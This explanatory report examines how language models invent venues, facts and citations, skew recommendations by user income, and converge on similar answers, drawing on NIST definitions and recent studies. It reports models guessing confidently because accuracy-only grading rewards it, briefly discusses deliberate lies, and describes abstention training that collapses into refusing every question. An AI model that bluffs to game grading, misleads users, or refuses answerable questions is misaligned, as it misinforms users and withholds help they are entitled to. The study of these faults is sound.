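# Confabulation and harmful bias in generative models as risks to information integrity

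## What information integrity means and how generative models can damage it

Information integrity is the degree to which people can trust information, tell fact from opinion in it, see how uncertain it is and trace it to its sources. Generative models are computer systems that produce new text, images or sound in response to a request. The best known are large language models, which produce the text in assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now ask these assistants questions they used to ask a search engine, a guidebook or a friend. The answers can fall short of information integrity even when the question is as ordinary as where to eat tonight. The assistant may recommend a restaurant that does not exist. It may recommend real restaurants but favour some kinds of place, or treat some kinds of customer differently. Or it may give a list that is fine in itself but much the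 same as the one everybody else gets.

In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models nearly a million times for exactly ten venues within five kilometres. The prompts covered 304 neighbourhoods in five US cities, with 320 invented users for each, who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. On average, 31.1% of the distinct names in the answers matched no venue in the researchers' database for that neighbourhood. For the newer models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was about 24%. Some of those names probably belong to real places, because a restaurant across town or one that opened after the researchers obtained their main data in 2024 would also fail the match. A second match against 2026 listings identified nearly the same neighbourhoods as the worst, which supports the geographical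 pattern more than the overall rate. Requiring exactly ten names also ruled out a shorter, safer answer.

The researchers then gave the models a fixed list of 100 real venues per neighbourhood and asked them to choose ten. The models almost stopped inventing names, but their choices still depended on who was asking. Venues picked for the richest users cost more than twice as much per transaction as those picked for the poorest, and tourists got more expensive suggestions than residents with the same income. Part of this is sensible because richer people can pay more, so the team repeated the test with the same generous budget in every prompt. The richest users' venues still cost about $13 more per transaction than the poorest users'.

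The fixed list also showed how similar the models' answers were. On average, a model never mentioned 41.5% of the listed venues in its answers to the 320 users, and different models tended to leave out the same places. All five omitted 18.8% of the venues, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions were independent. Agreement alone is not a fault, since a good restaurant critic also leaves places out. But the models' choices seem to reflect how much people write about a venue more than how much they like it, because a venue's number of Yelp reviews predicted whether it appeared far better than its Yelp rating did.

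### How a language model produces an answer

All of these faults can come out of one procedure. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

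P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents whether the answer is true. The name of a real Italian restaurant on the right street gets a high probability if the training text mentions it often, but if the text hardly mentions the street, a name that merely sounds like an Italian restaurant may get a high probability instead.

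The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable, which produces a base model. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, explains that this text isn't labelled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because both follow regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. For the research paper behind the post, which has the same title, the researchers asked a leading open-source model for the birthday of one of their own number, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

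Details about a little-known restaurant, like a person's birthday, are hard for a model to infer from general patterns, whereas spelling follows rules it can learn. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer recorded visits and fewer online reviews.

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, and reward it for passing tests. This changes which answers are probable, including how likely the model is to respond that it has no answer. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) treats next-token prediction as the main driver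 of a model's behaviour even after this stage. The procedure does stay the same, but it is easy to read too much into this claim, because post-training can shift the probabilities a long way.

The same account could also explain skew and sameness. If writers associate wealth with tasting menus, a model that reproduces the patterns of their writing will tend to make the same association, and models trained on overlapping text will tend to assign similar probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the omissions that their five models shared, but this is an inference because they examined the models' answers and not the training data.

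An assistant can supplement its training with retrieval, in which software turns the question into one or more searches, fetches documents, and adds passages from them to the text that the model continues. The model still predicts text in the same way, but it now has the relevant facts to work from if the search found them. The fixed list of 100 venues amounted to retrieval under ideal conditions, and it nearly eliminated invented names. Live web search was less effective. When Chen and colleagues connected GPT-6 Luna to the web, the share of unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities, and in three of the five the answers omitted more real venues than before.

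Results from Bali look much better. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compared 2,208 answers from four assistants with web search against a near-complete register of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars. Invented venues made up 0.08% of all mentions. Search should not be credited with the whole difference from the American 24%, because the studies used different methods. Chen and colleagues counted each distinct name once, whereas Pitenin counted every mention, including repeated mentions of popular real cafés. Pitenin also looked up names missing from the register and added the venues that turned out to exist. Norly, which paid for and carried out the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.

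The more common error in Bali was an out-of-date answer. The assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times. Pitenin describes the agreement between systems as low, though by the study's overlap measure any two of them shared roughly 10 to 14 of their top twenty venues. Whether that is low is debatable, since two random picks of twenty from that register would usually have no venue in common.

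Retrieval also helps to distinguish chatbots from AI summaries, which people often treat as the same thing. A chatbot is a program that someone opens to ask questions. The user can follow up, and the answer may come from training alone or from a search, depending on the product and the question. An AI summary is a generated answer placed above ordinary search results, such as Google's AI Overviews, and the reader may not have wanted to consult an AI. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, presents Overviews as a quick way to get the gist of a complicated question and a starting point for following links. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google's system runs several related searches on subtopics and composes one text from the results. Many searches produce no Overview, because Google shows one only when its systems determine that it adds something to the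 normal results. An error rate for a chatbot working without search is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of AI summaries.

### The definitions in NIST's profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given these faults official names. The generative AI profile to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use such systems, lists twelve risks. One is confabulation, defined as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers output that strays from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same exchange. Most people call this hallucination, but some commenters told NIST they disliked that word because it attributes a human trait to a machine. Researchers still dispute what the term covers.

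NIST groups bias and uniformity under one heading, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", because each can contribute to the other. The definition covers the amplification of historical and social biases, differences in how well a system works for different groups or languages, and unwanted uniformity that skews the output. NIST's examples include image generators that show too few women and members of racial minorities when asked for a picture of a chief executive or a judge, and language models that perform worse in languages other than English. The two problems are distinct, and either can occur without the other. Harmful bias is a systematic distortion in a model's output, or in its quality, that disadvantages a group, a language or a viewpoint. Homogenisation means that output, or human work made with it, varies less than a stated comparison.

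NIST takes its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research roadmap. The term covers how a society creates, exchanges and consumes information, which is too broad to use as a standard. The description of *high-integrity* information is more useful. Such information is accurate, distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion and inference, acknowledges uncertainty, and is clear about how much it has been checked. Readers can trace it to its original sources and reasonably estimate when it will go out of date. By this standard, a bare list of ten restaurants does badly even if all ten exist, because readers cannot tell where the names came from or how old the information is. The information about the closed venues in Bali fails the last criterion, since it was once true but had gone out of date.

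These definitions may lose their official standing. NIST is revising the parent document, its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's web page still lists the 2024 profile.

### Error without intent

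Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is the same kind of content, but someone produces or spreads it in order to deceive or do harm, so the two can look identical.

A case from Tasmania shows the unintended kind. In *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN on an AI-generated blog post that recommended "tranquil" hot springs in northern Tasmania. Euronews (2026) reported that the post ranked Weldborough Hot Springs among the state's seven best hot-spring experiences for 2026. Weldborough has never had any hot springs, but tourists went there to look for them, with no apparent benefit to the tour company.

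Most public worry about AI and truth concerns deliberate deception, such as fake videos, propaganda and impersonation. In those cases, someone uses the model to spread content they know is false, and the remedy is largely to find and stop that person. An unintended error may involve no such person, since the developer did not want the falsehood, the user asked in good faith, and whoever passes the answer on may believe it. Such errors can arise in any ordinary use, which is why they should be studied separately. One grouping of risks suggested by NIST makes them easy to overlook, because it classes confabulation and harmful bias as malfunctions of the model but places information integrity under misuse by humans. Yet NIST's discussion of information integrity also acknowledges that generative AI can ease the unintentional spread of falsehoods at scale, particularly when they start as confabulations.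 Deliberate deception still matters where it produces errors that the user never intended, for instance when someone plants false web pages and an assistant's search picks them up.

### From a single fault to a degraded source

NIST called the downstream scale and impact of confabulations "difficult to estimate" because the uses of generative AI and their effects vary so widely. The estimate is easier to make in parts. A restaurant invented by a model wastes one person's evening. Four conditions have to hold before such errors can degrade the information that a whole society relies on.

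To damage information integrity, a fault must appear in answers people read, not only in laboratory tests. The answer must also be worse than what the person would otherwise have relied on, such as a guidebook that may be out of date or a friend who may misremember. NIST notes that any claim of harm presumes such a baseline, and with bias the choice of baseline is itself contentious. People must also fail to correct the fault, either because they do not notice it or because they do not bother. Finally, the fault must persist in a source that others share, such as a website, a court record, an encyclopedia or the training data of a later model.

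For false statements the conditions combine roughly as a product:

lasting damage ≈ answers read × share with a fault × share of those worse than the alternative × share left uncorrected × share that persists

Each share is a fraction of what passed the previous step, so if any share is zero, the total is zero. A benchmark's hallucination rate gives at most one of these factors. A low rate might do more damage among a very large number of trusting readers than a high rate would among wary ones. In Tasmania the error reached readers, and some of them set out before anyone corrected it. The company then deleted the page, which removed the falsehood from at least that source.

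Skewed and uniform answers fit the chain less well. A list that steers poorer users away from certain restaurants can consist entirely of true statements, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. People can detect uniformity only by comparing many users' answers, and someone looking for dinner has no reason to do that.

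## Confabulation: what counts as one and why models produce them

A confabulation is false or unfounded content that a model presents as fact. This definition is close to NIST's, but both leave some cases unclear, and researchers must decide how to classify those cases before they can count confabulations.

Fiction that a user requests doesn't count as confabulation. A story set at the Weldborough hot springs will contain false statements, but the model isn't presenting them as fact. OpenAI's 2025 research paper makes the same exception. If the model added a historical note to the story and got the history wrong, the note would count as confabulation.

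An outdated fact is also a confabulation if the model states it as current. The assistants in Bali that recommended closed cafés falsely implied that people could still eat there. It still helps to count outdated answers separately from invented ones, because their causes differ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) lists old training data among the causes of false output, but also proves that some models would produce falsehoods even if the world never changed.

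Whether a faithful summary of a false source is a confabulation depends on its wording. An assistant's summary of the Tasmanian blog post is true if it attributes the claim to the post. If it simply tells the reader to visit Weldborough's hot springs, it presents a falsehood as fact, which is a confabulation even though it matches the source. Studies of summarisation and translation would usually score this differently, because they compare the output with the document the model received. An error by that measure is a *closed-domain* hallucination, and a text full of falsehoods can get a perfect score if it matches its source.

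When a model gives a true answer with an invented citation, only the citation is a confabulation, because it falsely claims that a certain article exists and supports the answer. If the article exists but does not support the answer, the answer is an ungrounded claim. The word "unfounded" in the definition also covers lucky guesses. A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but the correct date has no better foundation than the wrong ones. Benchmarks mostly miss lucky guesses because the grader sees only a correct answer.

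Deliberate lies are the hardest case. A lie fits the definition because it is false content presented as fact, but calling it a lie also implies that the system had the right answer available and produced a wrong one in order to mislead. Kalai and Vempala note that a model whose statement disagrees with its training data "may be said to *lie*", but this usage is too loose to be useful, because if all the training data were true, every mistake would be a lie. Asking the same question in another way is a better test, but it isn't conclusive, because models often get a fact right in one setting and wrong in another with no sign of any strategy. The practical approach is to count lies with other false output and investigate their cause separately.

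### Rival names

Kalai and Vempala quote Merriam-Webster's 2023 definition of *hallucination*, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". OpenAI's paper acknowledges that the phenomenon has little in common with human hallucination, which is a fault of perception. *Confabulation* comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false recollections, without intending to deceive. This analogy is closer, but it still compares models to people, so it does not fully answer the objection that NIST heard.

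Some researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the user's prompt. In an example from OpenAI's paper, models were asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models answered as high as 7, although the prompt contained the word. An extrinsic error, such as a wrong birthday, contradicts the training data or the outside world. The distinction is useful because looking things up can correct an extrinsic error but not a miscount.

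In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the narrow sense as one in which the model lacks the knowledge to support an answer, so its answers are arbitrary and contradict one another when someone repeats the question. The three birthdays that a model gave for Adam Kalai fit this sense exactly. A misconception that a model repeats every time is a confabulation only in NIST's sense, but it probably does more harm, since asking again seems to confirm it.

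The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater rejected all of these words in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They took their preferred term from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care. On their view, a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, with no concern for truth, so it is misleading to treat the false ones as malfunctions. This describes a base model well, but it is less accurate for an assistant that developers have rewarded for correct answers. The term also applies equally to true output, so nobody can use it to count errors.

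### Why base models produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala later extended their statistical account with two colleagues in the OpenAI paper, a revised version of which appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They start by comparing the task of generating valid text with that of judging whether a text is valid. They prove that generating is at least as hard as judging, in the sense that a model that would judge badly must also generate errors.

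The setting is simple. There is a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors. The training text contains no errors at all, which is generous to the model. The judging test consists half of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It "accepts" a text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "rejects" it otherwise. The result is:

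err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the model misjudges in the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

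The proof considers the two ways of misjudging a text separately. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts one only if its probability of generating that error is above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that together make up 30% of the training distribution. They are 15% of the test, so they add 0.15 to err_iiv. If the model is well calibrated, it also places about 30% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Very little of this can fall on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore fall on errors, which is again twice 0.15. The two terms subtracted in the formula account for the small share on valid texts and for any calibration error.

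The bound on err is close to zero for spelling, because a good model rarely misjudges whether a word is spelled correctly. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model judges them little better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and the bound approaches one.

The argument requires δ to be small, meaning that the model is well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because if the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions. OpenAI's paper reprints a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The same bound would apply to any system that fits the distribution of text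 this closely, whether or not it produces one word at a time, so confabulation cannot be blamed on word-by-word generation alone.

### The birthday example

Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Facts that appear only once matter because their share of the training data can be used to estimate how often a new statement will concern something the data don't cover. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday is 200 in 1,000. A new statement from the same source would therefore concern someone whose birthday isn't in the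 data about 20% of the time. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A calibrated model reproduces the proportion, so about 20% of its birthday statements concern people whose birthdays it never saw. Kalai and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper why it cannot do well on them. Nothing in training depended on those dates, so they could just as well have been drawn at random after training ended, and the model will get these dates wrong 364 times in 365.

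In the theory behind the example, the errors fall on facts that the model never saw, and the number of facts seen once only indicates how many of those there are. A model that memorised every birthday in its training data would therefore still have this error rate. Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem either. The model learns to abstain as often as the people who wrote the text, but it still gives a date where they would have given one.

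The exact version subtracts some small terms:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that appear exactly once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus δ. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

The assumptions are strong. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version assumes that each document contains one fact, that the training data contains no false statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The later version adds prompts but assumes that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training data. Real users don't, so the formula can't reliably predict an assistant's error rate. However, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training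 Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied the share of one-off facts in controlled simulations, hallucination changed as the theory predicted.

### Why the fault survives post-training

The bound applies to base models. Post-training can break the calibration that produces the errors, and it does reduce them. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, as it does for a student in an exam that does not penalise wrong answers.

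In a review of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score below a confabulation.

The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. Kalai and colleagues reported the results in the first three rows of the table, and the scores in the last two rows are calculated from them.

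| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if each error costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Measured by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the other. Subtracting a penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. Both models then score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher than either.

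Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A developer chooses a threshold t, the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2). Take a model that is 60% sure of an answer, meaning that it is right on 60% of such questions. Its expected score from answering is

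0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so it should abstain. At 75% the expected score is exactly zero, and above that it pays to answer. Under ordinary grading the same model would expect 0.6 from answering and nothing from abstaining. With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1 and the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer there too. The right behaviour depends on the stakes, which is why the proposal puts them in the question.

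Models do respond to such instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Most of the additional answers were wrong. Right answers rose by under six percentage points, to 21.8%, while wrong answers rose by 56 points, to 76.7%.

The researchers also tested whether the grading rule would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score of all four models at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four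 scored below zero without the remedy, so they were answering too often even when told the penalty for errors.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason assistants still confabulate, because nobody has compared otherwise similar laboratories that graded their models differently. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that spreads responsibility across the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for a developer. The researchers acknowledge one practical limit, which is that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

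### Whether confabulation is inevitable

The proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration. Some readers have taken the title to mean that confabulation is unavoidable, but Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject that reading. OpenAI's paper describes a trivial system that never confabulates. It answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

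*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) does claim that confabulation is inevitable, and gives three arguments. One adapts Cantor's diagonal method. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. The paper also claims that every model is wrong infinitely often, but the printed proof contains a slip. It assigns question k to model "k mod (k+1)", which equals k, so it guarantees only one wrong answer per model. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model would fix this.

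The next argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it for all programs. If a model failed on only finitely many programs, someone could add a table of those exceptions and obtain the algorithm that Turing ruled out. So the model must fail on infinitely many. The last argument is that a finite model cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts without loss.

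All three are weaker than they sound. The halting proof requires the model to output yes or no, and the diagonal proof counts any departure from the constructed truth as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal but treat it as evidence that the model is incomplete. For a user, an incomplete answer is very different from a false one. Despite its title, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes this objection to similar earlier proofs. It adds that real inputs have limited length, so nobody can ask infinitely many of them.

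A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a novel would have infinitely many failures, but no user would ever encounter them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small. The amount of data needed may be enormous, so this result too concerns what is possible in principle rather than in practice.

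A trade-off remains between avoiding hallucinations and answering questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains never hallucinates, so the question is how many inputs a reliable system can still answer. Impossibility proofs give little information about that number for the questions people ordinarily ask.

### Errors on facts that models have seen often

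Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they appear more than once in its training data. Most papers appear on many web pages because authors and publishers advertise their work, yet fabricated citations are among the best-known confabulations. The finding doesn't rule out such errors, but it implies that missing data can't explain them.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the wrong titles to poor models, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" for a similar reason. It receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its written reasoning first, counts correctly.

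*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes the role of limited memory more precisely. It assumes that a model has seen every true fact in training. If true facts are sparse among a vast number of plausible statements, a model with too little memory to store them all exactly will tend to treat many false statements as true. On this account, repeating the facts more often in training would not be enough, because the model would still lack the memory to store them.

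Another explanation is that models misuse facts they can recall. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that a frequent association in the training text can override a decisive detail in the question. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but many models recommend walking, presumably because that is the usual advice for short distances in the training text.

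For their main test, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. When the prompt gave only the two names as options, without profiles, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Across all the models and settings, no more than 5.5% of the errors were on questions where the model also got both facts wrong when asked separately. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

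So missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The evidence that frequency matters is much weaker. Hu and colleagues prove that a model will favor the more frequent association, but the proof depends largely on their assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. They could not measure how often any association occurs in the training data. When they used Wikipedia page views, article length and links as a measure of fame, the result was the opposite of what the frequency explanation would suggest: every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. They conclude that specific associations matter, such as the one between a person and an award, which is plausible but untested.

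*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) also found little sign of a frequency effect. When models had to match medical terms to standard codes, the correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04. But the study measured frequency in the test dataset, which may have little to do with frequency in the training data, so the result does not contradict the birthday theory.

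### Detecting confabulation from varying answers

If a model has no basis for an answer, its answer will often change when someone asks again. Farquhar and colleagues built a detector on this, which they called semantic entropy. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) sets out the steps. Software asks the same question several times, with the model set to vary its output. It groups together the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Then it measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

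H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. If every answer is the same, H is zero. Kalai's three different birthdays, weighted equally, give log 3, or about 1.1. A high value is a warning that the answer may be arbitrary. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, looks for sentences that other samples of the same answer contradict.

The great advantage of these methods is that they need no reference source, but they have to generate each answer several times. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that aim to obtain the same signal with less computation. It also notes that semantic entropy detects only hallucinations in Farquhar's narrow sense.

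Detectors can miss an error that a model makes consistently. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on their scientist questions, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each detector by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.53 and SelfCheckGPT 0.58, while a checker with access to both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. That checker had an advantage because it was given the evidence, but its score suggests that when a model repeats the same wrong answer, checking the answer against outside evidence can catch the error.

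### Training models to abstain

Several groups in 2026 went beyond grading and rewarded models for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice medical questions with two small models. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It declined 41% of the questions and answered about 49% correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before. It therefore avoided 22 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost up to 19 right ones. This trade-off might be worthwhile in medicine but not where wrong answers do little harm.

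The same reward led the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, to abstain on everything, although it had never abstained when the penalty for abstaining was 0.5. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model so rarely produced "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

*KARL* (2026) helps to explain this instability. Rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but made abstention disappear, which directly supports the claim that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess. To fix this, the researchers tried a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, but training could then collapse into constant abstention. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. Early on, most attempts at a hard question are wrong, so abstaining usually scores better. Once every response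 in the sample is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model has nothing left to learn from, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A scoring rule can give the best behaviour the highest score and still fail to train a model to behave that way. The paper's fix resembles a method by Damani and colleagues (2025), who reward a model both for being right and for stating its confidence accurately.

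Other groups adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the +1, 0, −1 scheme fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Its own scheme gives abstention +1 when every attempt at a question fails, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that search the web. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model without abstention training answers the question correctly. A correction discourages the assistant from refusing too much or too little overall.

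These schemes make the incentive stronger on very easy and very hard questions, but they don't make the model more cautious. In the search scheme, before the correction, answering earns p on average, which is more than 1 − p whenever p is above one half. A model trained this way would still answer a question about a drug dose when it was 60% sure.

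## How often AI assistants and search summaries are wrong

Published error rates for AI assistants and search summaries range from 4% to 90%. Much of the spread comes from testers measuring different things. Recall benchmarks measure what a model can answer without looking anything up. Other tests measure whether an answer's cited pages support it, how journalists or AI graders rate answers about the news, or whether an assistant repeats a falsehood already circulating. An assistant can do well on one test and badly on another.

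### Recall without sources

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual recall with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Its scoring matches the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

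hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of partly or not at all.

The current results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show how much an error rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of all the questions that it answered wrongly, 12%. Its hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is about 12/21, or 57% (because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%).

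Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly. But it also answered at most about two-thirds of them correctly, because its net score can be no higher than 64, the lowest of the top three scores, which all belong to settings of Fable 5.2.

Which of the two is better depends on how much an error matters. If each wrong answer took away three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's net score would fall from 67 to 43, and a model with Carbon's hallucination rate could beat it by answering half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

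Models have improved quickly on this test. At its launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was barely above zero. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the progress. The scores also show little sign that developers trained their models on the questions. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original set, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

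These questions are hard, though, and the models had to answer them from memory. An AI summary, by contrast, gives readers links to pages that are supposed to back it up.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the largest test of those links, covered 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Searches phrased as questions produced one 65% of the time, and other searches less than 10% of the time.

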